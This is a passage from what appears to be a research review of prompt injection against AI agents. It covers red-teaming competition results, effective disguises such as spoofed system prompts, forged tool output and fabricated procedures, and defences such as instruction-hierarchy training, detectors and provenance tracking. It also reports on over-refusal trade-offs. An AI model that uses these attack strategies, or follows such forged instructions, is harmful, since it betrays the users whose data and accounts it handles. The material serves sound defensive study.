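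Dziemian and colleagues seem to overstate their results by calling them an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to attacks of this kind. The rates are averages over every attempt, including early experiments and attempts by beginners, so a skilled attacker with the same access could do better. Participants could also test an attack privately before submitting it for the judges to score. Successes make up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submitted.

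Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Participants eventually succeeded in attacking Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus 4.5 in 13. Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, but participants saw the models under random aliases, so they could not knowingly favour one company's models.

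Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts in tool-use scenarios, 3.1% in screen-based ones and 2.5% in coding ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they came from real transcripts and resembled the models' safety training. Models that scored higher on a difficult science test were slightly more resistant, but chance could explain the pattern (p = 0.3). Which company trained the model mattered more. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same science score, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

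### Which disguises worked

To sort the attempts by strategy, Gemini 3 Flash described the tactics in each submission, software grouped similar descriptions, and Gemini 3 Pro and the researchers reduced the groups to 27 strategies. They then labelled every attempt with the strategies it used. These are the rates for the strategies closest to fabricated procedures and spoofed metadata:

| What the attempt imitated | Attempts | Success rate |
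|---|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Delimiters or other markers of structure | 56,603 | 4.0% |
| Earlier messages between user and agent | 56,909 | 3.7% |
| Output from a tool or service | 38,100 | 3.7% |
| An error and its recovery procedure | 14,279 | 3.7% |
| A system prompt | 81,879 | 3.6% |
| An authority or the user | 111,270 | 3.4% |
| All attempts, with or without these disguises | 271,588 | 3.2% |

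The rows overlap because most attempts combined several strategies. About 30% of all attempts imitated a system prompt and 41% impersonated an authority or the user, and an attempt that did both counts in both rows. If such an attempt succeeded, we cannot tell from the table which disguise was responsible, or whether either was. The overlap might also explain why every disguise has a higher success rate than the overall average. An attempt labelled with six strategies counts towards six success rates, so if attempts that combine more strategies succeed more often, they raise most of the rates.

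Participants also chose which models to attack, and this could affect a strategy's measured success rate more than the strategy itself. Suppose a strategy has no effect, and participants divide their attempts with it evenly between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Its success rate would be 4.5%. If they made 40% of the attempts on Gemini and 60% on Opus, the rate would be 3.7%. That difference of 0.8 percentage points is more than twice the gap between forged tool outputs and impersonated authority.

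Even a large number of attempts does not make small gaps between approaches reliable, because the attempts are not independent. The 50 most active participants produced about 88% of the activity, and one person could make thousands of attempts with a single approach. An ordinary significance test assumes independence, so even a gap of 0.3 points can look real. Emotional appeals did noticeably worse, at 1.6%, though that rate is based on only 1,152 attempts.

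Imitating the model's reasoning had the highest success rate, but most of the models had their reasoning switched off. The competition therefore provides little evidence of how well this disguise works on a model that reasons before acting.

### From one model to another

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models from the competition and on two others. Every attack had already worked at least once, so the success rates were much higher than in the competition: 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, followed 16% of the attacks, far fewer than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

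Attacks that had worked on resistant models often worked on weaker ones too. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Selection probably explains much of this, since an attack has to be strong to get past a resistant model. Passing a test made of attacks found on weak models therefore gives a developer little reassurance.

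In these reruns, attacks that imitated structure with false delimiters, conversation turns or tool calls did relatively well, succeeding about 30% of the time, compared with 27% for attacks that used false reasoning. But most of the attacks came from weaker models, so the ranking might not hold for stronger ones.

Some attacks worked in many scenarios with only a few words changed. One group of 63 attacks presented the whole conversation as a simulation with its own controls, and these succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Another group of 11 used a kind of fabricated procedure, formal documents that claimed to replace the agent's usual guidelines, and these succeeded in eight scenarios and on five models. One participant wrote the whole first group and another wrote the whole second group, so the attacks worked this widely because two people reused what had succeeded.

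### The 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes Agent Red Teaming, an earlier and larger competition on the same platform. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. Participants could attack directly, by chatting with the agent as its user, or indirectly, through data the agent read. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%.

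The gap appears in every category of harm that included both kinds of attack. For forbidden actions, such as misusing a tool, attacks through text from tools and documents succeeded 36.8% of the time, compared with 4.2% for attacks by users. This is reasonably good evidence that the agents of early 2025 were less resistant to the first kind of attack, although participants again chose which scenarios and models to attack.

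The figures of 27.1% in 2025 and 3.2% in 2026 are not comparable, so the fall is not good evidence of rapid progress. The 2025 paper divides successes by user sessions, while Dziemian and colleagues divide by attempts. Dividing the 2025 successes by attempts gives about 3.4% for direct and indirect attacks together. The 2026 competition also had different scenarios and usually required the agent to hide what it had done.

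The most common strategies in 2025 included false system prompts, false reasoning and altered session data. An attacker who alters session data makes the agent believe that a new session has begun or that the recorded facts about the current one have changed, so that a forbidden action appears to be allowed. This counts as spoofed metadata in this report. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* records a successful attack of this kind against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models in that competition.

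The organisers kept 4,700 strong attacks as a private benchmark. Models broke a rule in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most models broke a rule in nearly all scenarios with ten.

### More realistic tasks

Both competitions used scenarios that their organisers had built for the purpose. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues published MetaPI, a toolkit that turns existing tests of ordinary ability into security tests. They applied it to AppWorld (a personal assistant working across several apps), VitaBench (an agent serving customers) and Terminal-Bench (an agent working at a command line). These tests already have detailed environments and long tasks, and other researchers keep improving them.

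MetaPI first runs the agent on an ordinary task and records what it reads and does. A language model searches the record for text that an outsider could have written and proposes a harmful goal. An attacking model then writes and revises an injection over up to 12 rounds. Finally, MetaPI puts the finished injection into the original environment and runs the agent again.

Wang and colleagues also set a rule for what counts as an injection. Someone with no part in the task, like Dana's outsider, has no right to influence it, so any harmful goal counts. Someone whose information the task needs may influence it within limits. For example, a job applicant who exaggerates their own skills is telling an ordinary lie, but ordering the agent to hire them or falsely stating that the personnel department has approved the appointment is an injection. Choi and colleagues similarly excluded invented work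 experience from agent data injection.

The three sources produced 183 attacks. With no defence, DeepSeek V4 Flash followed 50.0% of them in AppWorld, 45.9% in VitaBench and 44.4% in Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 resisted better in AppWorld, but attacks still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Success rates also depended on which model wrote the attacks. Three models reached at least 50%, but a GPT model reached only 29% because it often refused to write injections, so testing with it alone would have made the agent look safer than it was.

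In AppWorld, attacks that changed an action the agent was already going to take, such as the amount of a payment, succeeded more often than those that added a new action. This fits Rashidi's observation that injections work best when the unwanted action resembles the task. However, the two kinds of attack also had different goals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that resemblance.

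Several defences that had almost eliminated successful attacks in *AgentDojo* did much worse in AppWorld. With either PromptArmor or MELON, which both try to detect injections, 35.4% of the AppWorld attacks still succeeded. Wang and colleagues changed the environment and also used attacks that adapt to their target, so the comparison does not show which change was responsible.

*LivePI* (May 2026) tested the open-source agent OpenClaw on a real rented server with test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and a cryptocurrency wallet that held a small balance. The 169 attacks tried to make the agent send out private information, turn off the firewall, run an outsider's program or transfer money. Some used a false chain of approvals, a false policy update or a notice that appeared to come from a trusted service. The researchers tested each model once on each attack.

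| Where the attack arrived | Attacks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public tutorials | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
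| All attacks | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

In the group-chat attacks, a stranger in the chat told the agent what to do, without any disguise. The researchers examined OpenClaw's code and found that it passed messages from any group member to the model with the user's role tag. Because this tag marked a stranger's message as the user's, a better model would not necessarily have resisted the attack. A simulation that bypassed OpenClaw's handling of chats would have missed this tagging fault.

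The totals in the last row depend heavily on how many attacks of each kind the researchers wrote. Fifteen of the 18 successes against Claude Opus 4.6 came from group chats. If each of the five sources had equal weight, the model's total would be about 30% instead of 10.7%. The rates for individual sources are more informative, except for code repositories, where four attacks are too few to estimate a rate.

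### What developers report

AI companies publish their own results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to TechFeed, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 uses a benchmark that the company developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI safety and standards. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and it replaced the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, on which Claude models had little room left to improve. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.2% of single attempts. When the attacker had 15 attempts, at least one succeeded in 2.0% of cases. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%.

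Agents that use a browser show a larger improvement. VentureBeat reports that professional testers hijacked Opus 4.8 about 31% of the time across 129 web environments without additional safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero for attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios.

The headline goes too far in suggesting that the problem is solved. In tests by Edelman and colleagues, Opus 5 carried out harmful requests about as often when they came from imitation user messages as when they came from the real user. These tests used different tasks and attacks, so the two results do not contradict each other. But a model can resist every attack in one set and still be vulnerable to a type of attack that the set does not include.

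Developers may also have an advantage on benchmarks that come from competitions. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company all the attacks on its own models so that the company could make those models more resistant. A later model could do well partly because it was trained on similar text.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. It also warns that, in at least some circumstances, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

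TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results from an August 2026 update to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card. GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses, succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. As in the 2025 competition, attacks succeeded more often when the text arrived through a tool than when it came from the user.

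OpenAI reported an attack success rate of 2.94% for Luna, while Wang and colleagues found a rate above 20% for the same model. Much of the gap could come from the number of tries. OpenAI counted single attempts, while MetaPI's attacker could revise each injection up to 12 times. Twelve independent attempts at 2.94% each would give about a 30% chance of at least one success. The attacks and tasks also differed.

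The setting can affect an attack's success rate even more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface with reasoning turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

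### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. If every attempt has the same probability of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts in the competition. At that rate, an attacker has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,000.

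Published results suggest that independence is a poor assumption. The Opus 4.5 figures in the table below are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. They come from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, so the single-attempt rate is higher than in the competition. The last column shows the formula's prediction based on the single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
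|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

In every row, repeated attempts succeeded less often than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attempts succeed 1% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half. The average is still 0.5%, so the formula predicts success in 99% of scenarios after 1,000 attempts, but the attacker will have succeeded in only about half.

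The competition results show the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of about 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and participants had spread their effort evenly, they would have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in 13. Uneven effort could explain part of the difference, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

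Attackers also learn, so later attempts can be more likely to succeed. In MetaPI, the attacking model's injections improved over the first few rounds. In the competition, successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady rate overall. For several models, they came faster at times, probably because participants had found an effective approach and begun to reuse it.

The calculation changes again if an attacker sends one email to 1,000 people who use the same assistant. All the attempts use the same text, so their results are likely to be similar, though not necessarily identical, because a model can respond differently to the same text each time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models that had originally followed them, at least half worked again, but many did not. At a success rate of 0.5%, such emails would compromise an average of five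 assistants per 1,000 recipients, but any one email might compromise none or several hundred.

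## Can training or filtering teach a model to resist?

If one injected email hijacks five assistants in every thousand, a developer can try to reduce that rate by retraining the model or adding a filter. A filter is a separate program that inspects what the agent reads or what it is about to do.

### Ranking instructions by authority

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, April 2024) proposed training models to rank instructions by source. The system message ranks highest, user messages come next, and text from tools ranks lowest. A model should follow lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with the higher-ranked ones and ignore those that are not.

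Researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different levels of priority. The correct response was the one the model would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, the correct response was the one the model would have given without seeing the lower-priority instruction. For example, if a search result contained an instruction to add a link, the model learned to give its original answer without the link.

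The training improved resistance on every main test, by up to 63%. It also helped against injections in the output of tools other than the browser, although the training examples included no such injections. Wallace and colleagues still expected powerful attacks to work.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* in principle counts a web link inviting the reader to click for a match score as a compatible instruction, but its training data treats every instruction in a web page as conflicting. An assistant that learned this perfectly would ignore a false records procedure, but it would also ignore a conference organiser's legitimate request for a receipt.

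### Training against an attacker that adapts

OpenAI published a newer version of this training in March 2026. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, rank four roles (system, developer, user and tool) and define the ranking formally. Let B with index i − 1 be the set of responses that are still acceptable after the higher roles' instructions, and let C with index i be the set that satisfies the next role's instructions. Then:

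$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A user's request for an answer in Spanish narrows the set of acceptable responses. But if the system message tells the model to keep a PIN secret and a user asks for it, no response can satisfy both, so the model ignores the user's request.

Taken literally, this rule would allow the records procedure. Dana's assistant can save a copy of the menu and then tell her the day of the lunch, so the two instructions do not conflict. Many fabricated procedures add a step without conflicting with the user's request. Excluding them requires another rule, such as the one in OpenAI's Model Spec that tool text has no authority by default.

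Each training task has a high-priority rule, a gap for a low-priority message, and a short program that checks whether the response keeps the rule. The rules are simple, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, so that a failure reflects wrong priorities rather than a difficult task. An attacking model writes a message for the gap, tests it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it within a fixed number of tries. The model being trained then responds several times and earns a reward for each response that passes the check.

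Guo and colleagues compared GPT-5-Mini before and after this training. Its average resistance across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal test of agent injections, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public test.

They also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts. The testers got the original model to break its rule in 36.2% of tasks and the retrained one in 11.7%, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task on the retrained model and 33 on the original. When a second copy of the retrained model checked each response, the rate fell to 7.1%. This is better evidence than the perfect internal score, because the testers could adapt. But the tasks were of the same types that the model had trained on, such as guarding a PIN, and none involved an agent with a mailbox.

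Other recent training sets also concentrate on conflicts between system and user instructions, including the one in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) and Hiera-Suite, which that paper describes. A model may apply what it learns from these conflicts to tool results, as GPT-5-Mini's injection scores suggest, but it gets little direct practice with tool results.

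### Separating instructions from data

StruQ, a method from 2024, trains a model to distinguish instructions from data. The program puts the instruction and the data in separate sections of the input, each with its own marker. In a training example, the instruction might be to summarise an email, and the email in the data section might end with a request for a poem about cheese. The target response is the summary alone. Wallace and colleagues point out that this teaches the model to ignore every instruction in the data section, including those compatible with the original instruction.

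SecAlign uses similar inputs but pairs each with two responses, one with the summary and one with the poem. Training makes the summary more likely relative to the poem, so the model also learns from an example of what to avoid. Meta SecAlign is a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B trained this way.

Some researchers have tried stronger ways to mark the sections. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) describes a method that adds a signal to the model's internal representation of every token, showing how much authority that token has. An attacker cannot type this signal into an email. But every token in the data section gets the same signal, so the real sender line in Dana's inbox and the forged one are marked identically. Choi and colleagues conclude that current training of this kind gives no protection within the data, and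 they suggest also training models to separate trusted from untrusted data there.

Meta SecAlign's developers reported that only 2% of *AgentDojo*'s standard attacks succeeded against the model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) raised the figure to 96% with attacks that adapted to the model. The training still slowed the attacker down, as a typical successful attack took 37 tries, compared with 14 on the original Llama model.

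Wang and colleagues later measured much lower attack success rates against Meta SecAlign, 2.1% in AppWorld and 11.8% in VitaBench. But it completed only 22.9% and 13.6% of the ordinary tasks, and an agent that fails at ordinary tasks will often fail at the attacker's too. The training may not be the cause of those low scores. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, Meta SecAlign completed 73% of *AgentDojo*'s ordinary tasks and the original Llama model 57%, so the newer tasks may be too hard for a model of this age.

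### Checking what goes in and what comes out

An input classifier is usually a small model that scores incoming text for signs of an injection. If the score passes a threshold, the program blocks the text before the agent reads it. Developers train these classifiers on both harmless text and known attacks.

A classifier has little to detect in the records procedure, because it reads like any office rule about keeping copies. To identify it as fake, the classifier would need information showing that Dana's company has no such rule. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, a fake company policy on rescheduled meetings got past a detector from the company Protect AI and caused the agent to delete a file.

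The note from Tomas is even harder to detect because it contains only a sender, a subject and a remark about lunch. Choi and colleagues suggest training classifiers to recognise forged structure. That might work, but people forward and quote messages, so real emails often contain sender and subject lines in their bodies. A classifier that blocked all such text would block a lot of ordinary email.

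An output checker is a second model that compares the proposed action with the user's request before the agent acts. This should catch crude attacks, such as an order to send the whole inbox to a stranger when Dana has asked about lunch. It might also catch the records procedure, because answering her question doesn't require saving a file.

It is hard to decide what the checker should read. If it reads the inbox, it also reads the false procedure and may accept the extra step as necessary. Limiting it to Dana's request excludes the false procedure, but also excludes the conference's real requirement for a receipt, so the checker may block that legitimate step along with the false one.

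Forged data leaves the user's task unchanged, so the agent's action still fits the request. Dana asked the assistant for a day, and it gives her one. The developer asked for the maintainer's fix, and the coding agent ran a command from a comment forged to look like the maintainer's. A checker that reads the same comments may make the same mistake about who wrote them. Choi and colleagues propose that the checker also verify how the agent read the data, but this would help only if the checker reads the data's structure more reliably than the agent does.

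MELON, another detector, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, such as summarising the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON attributes the call to the outside text. This test suits injected orders, but a forged comment may cause no action by itself. In the second run, nobody has asked for the maintainer's fix, so the agent has no reason to run the command and there is no matching call to detect. In Choi and colleagues' measurements, most existing defences failed to stop forged data reliably.

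### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Ten were for prompt injection and two were for jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content from a model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but their tests had used fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones.

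The new tests followed each original paper's procedure where possible but used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Automated attackers saw how the defended system responded and revised their text. More than 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and in every case tested against StruQ.

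The table gives results for seven of the defences on *AgentDojo*. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. The other five are detectors. The first three columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Standard attacks succeeded | Adaptive attacks succeeded | Adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini |
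|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

MELON and PIGuard stopped every standard attack on Gemini, but most adaptive attacks got past them. PIGuard held up best of the seven defences on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. Sandwiching, which reminds the model of the user's task, had little effect on either attack success or ordinary task completion. Nasr and colleagues explain that many successful attacks presented the harmful action as a prerequisite for the user's task. A reminder does not help if the model treats the harmful action as part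 of that task.

These conditions favoured the attacker. The automated search could make up to 800 tries on each scenario, and it received the detectors' confidence scores. Dana's outsider gets no such feedback from her assistant, but could test attacks on another copy of the same product and send Dana only the version that worked. This testing need not take long, since successful searches against Gemini took a median of between 13 and 46 tries, depending on the defence.

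At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Many participants worked on each scenario and the search ran only once, so this does not show that a typical person is a better attacker than the search. But a defence can pass an automated test and still fail against people.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, though their results are evidence against relying on one to stop a determined attacker.

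### How much has training helped?

One reply is that the models themselves have improved since then. In Choi and colleagues' tests, only 0.2% of *AgentDojo*'s older instruction injections worked on GPT-5.2. According to The Decoder, attackers given 15 attempts on Gray Swan's newer benchmark succeeded in 2.6% of cases against Claude Mythos 5, 2.8% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists injections better than Sonnet 4.6 did.

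An attacker who sends a familiar injection to thousands of people will now succeed against far fewer of them than in 2024. Developers rarely publish enough to show how much of this improvement comes from training, but Guo and colleagues' comparison of one model before and after training is good evidence that training accounts for some of it.

Research on image recognition also gives reason to expect more from the newer training than from SecAlign's. It showed that training on a fixed set of attacks soon fails against new ones, and that meaningful resistance comes from training against attacks that adapt. Nasr and colleagues make the same point about language models, and Guo and colleagues, whose team included Nasr, trained GPT-5-Mini this way. But when they continued to train an attacking model against the finished version, the attacker's success rate gradually climbed.

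A model that resists familiar attacks may still fail against new ones. In the table, GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted all of *AgentDojo*'s standard attacks, but 75% of the adaptive ones succeeded. The gap is smaller in newer models, though Wang and colleagues' revised attacks still succeeded more than 20% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Ye and colleagues suspect that models resist by memorising known attacks instead of identifying who is speaking, which would explain why new wording works so much better.

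Most of the progress has also been against injected instructions. GPT-5.2's resistance to such instructions did not carry over to forged data, and training a model to treat a whole tool result as one block of data does not address that weakness.

The 2026 review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* concludes that instruction hierarchies reduce the risk without eliminating it, and notes that most evaluations tested models alone rather than deployed agents. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Training therefore helps, but it is not enough for an agent that could do serious damage in a single successful attack.

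### False alarms

Injections are rare, so even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms. Let *r* be the share of pages that contain an injection, *d* the share of injections that the filter detects, and *f* the share of harmless pages that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is:

$$\frac{rd}{rd+(1-r)f}$$

Khodayari and colleagues found injections at about one web address in 124,000. A filter that detected all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages would raise about 1,240 false alarms for each injection it caught. A deliberately targeted agent would encounter more injections, but most of what it reads would still be harmless.

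Simple defences can balance security and ordinary performance better than elaborate ones. In AppWorld, Wang and colleagues found that spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks on DeepSeek V4 Flash from 50% to 25%, while the model's score on ordinary tasks fell from 82.5% to 80.4%. With MELON, 35.4% of attacks succeeded and the score fell to 65.1%. The percentages are consistent with only 48 attacks, so the two defences differ by about five successful attacks, but MELON clearly reduced performance on ordinary tasks.

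Training can also make a model too suspicious. Guo and colleagues included harmless tasks that resemble attacks in their training, such as a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential, and counted a refusal as a failure. When they left these tasks out, average resistance rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

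Even with those tasks included, the retrained GPT-5-Mini did somewhat worse in ordinary chat. Its responses beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model 66% of the time, down from 71%, and its score for matching users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Guo and colleagues call these slight regressions, but OpenAI's summary lists both results under the heading "No capability regressions".

Guo and colleagues' refusal tests do not show whether an agent still follows legitimate instructions in tool results. The tests mostly involve secrets and passwords, whereas Dana's assistant must decide whether to send a receipt to an address it found in an email. *AgentDyn*, where two filters left an agent almost unable to work, would be a better test.

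## Can the system around the model limit the harm?

Training and filtering both depend on a model correctly judging whether a text is genuine. The program around the model runs every tool call, so it can refuse one whatever the model has concluded. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls this containment. It limits the tools, data and passwords an affected agent can reach, rather than trying to keep injected text out. Several designs apply this idea, and the two messages in Dana's inbox show where each design helps.

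### Fixed plans and rules for actions

In a fixed-plan design, the agent chooses its steps before it reads any outside content. For Dana's question, a planner would write two steps (search the inbox, then answer), and a separate executor would carry them out. The records procedure fails because the plan has no step that saves a file. The note from Tomas still works because the executor can read the inbox, take the forged record for a real one and return "Thursday" without departing from the plan.

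A more detailed plan would give the attacker less influence over the agent. Choi and colleagues consider fixing the exact arguments of every tool call in advance, but an agent with such a plan cannot adapt to what it finds. Dana's assistant, for example, could not register her for the conference, because the plan would have to include the address for the receipt before the assistant had read the email that contains it.

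Progent, another design, leaves the plan open and checks each tool call against a set of rules. The rules can cover a tool's arguments as well as its name, so a rule might let the assistant save files only in a folder Dana has chosen. That rule could stop the records procedure. It would not stop the wrong lunch date, because answering Dana is the assistant's job. If she had instead asked it to send her dietary requirements to the lunch organiser, a rule limiting recipients to company addresses would block an outsider's address but not the wrong colleague's.

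Choi and colleagues consider it laborious to write these rules by hand for an agent with many tools, and they know of no practical way to generate detailed and accurate rules automatically.

*LivePI* shows how well rules can work when the people writing them know which attacks to expect. The researchers put a text filter in front of the agent OpenClaw and a gate between the agent and its tools. The gate allows each tool call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The researchers added seven rules to the built-in ones to cover resources on the test machine, such as the cryptocurrency wallet. With this defence in place, none of the 169 attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded, compared with 46 without it. In a separate test on ordinary work, the gate held 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one.

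The researchers tailored the rules to their own attacks and do not claim that the defence would protect other agents. Many of the tools in the ordinary tasks fell outside the seven rules, so an agent with more sensitive tools would probably interrupt its user more often. The researchers also counted an attack as stopped once the gate had sent it to a person, so the success rate of zero holds only if the person refuses every time.

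### A second model that cannot act

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the agent's work between two models. The main model reads only trusted data and chooses the tools. A quarantined model reads the emails but has no tools. The program stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable, which the main model can pass to a tool without seeing its contents.

If the quarantined model follows the records procedure, nothing happens, because it can't save a file. The forged note still works, because it doesn't require a tool. The quarantined model finds "Thursday" in what looks like a message from Tomas, and the program inserts that answer into the reply to Dana.

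Some designs also restrict what the quarantined model can return. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports with the help of a second model, which reads each report and must answer one question with one of three fixed words. Each call then gives the report's author at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the main agent, which is too little to carry an order to publish some code. But a question about which working day a lunch falls on has only five possible answers, and an attacker who wants the answer to be Thursday could still get it.

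### Tracking where data came from

In 2025, Debenedetti and others introduced CaMeL, which adds labels to the two-model design. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. The main model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it and calls the tools. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call.

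Labels also have to follow data through each calculation. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the usual rule for a value z that derives from x and y:

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

The symbol ⊔ denotes the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both labels. So if x is trusted and y is untrusted, z is untrusted.

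With the forged note, the quarantined model still returns "Thursday" and wrongly attributes the note to Tomas. The interpreter labels the answer untrusted regardless of that attribution, because it has a record that the answer derives from an inbox containing an outsider's text. The outsider cannot change the label by writing an email, since the interpreter stores labels separately from the text. A policy against untrusted data in the final answer would then stop the reply. Choi and colleagues extended CaMeL's policies to cover final answers in this way.

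The same policy could also stop a correct answer. If the real Tomas had announced the lunch by email, the quarantined model might have read his message together with the newsletter, and the answer would have had the same untrusted label. To let the real message through, the system would need to track each email separately and have a policy that accepts colleagues' addresses.

A document can influence an action without any of its text being copied. Suppose the program sets a reminder for Thursday if the newsletter mentions a change of day, and for Tuesday otherwise. Both days come from the trusted program, but the newsletter determines which one the assistant uses. Security researchers call this an implicit flow. CaMeL tracks such flows in its strict mode but not in its normal mode. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to systems of several agents, notes that the interpreter can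 still miss some, particularly when a value depends on a branch of the program that did not run.

### Random identifiers and stripped delimiters

Two methods that require fewer resources make false records harder to write. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the click attack because it gives page elements random identifiers. Choi and colleagues applied the same idea to JSON records by adding a random suffix to each field name and telling the model to trust only fields with the correct suffix. In Dana's inbox, the outsider's imitation of the sender field would lack the suffix that marks the real one.

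In tests on six models without an agent around them, this defense reduced attack success on JSON from 31.3–43.3% to at most 3.0%. Success stayed that low even when the attacker used the correct suffix, perhaps because the added instruction made the models read the structure more carefully.

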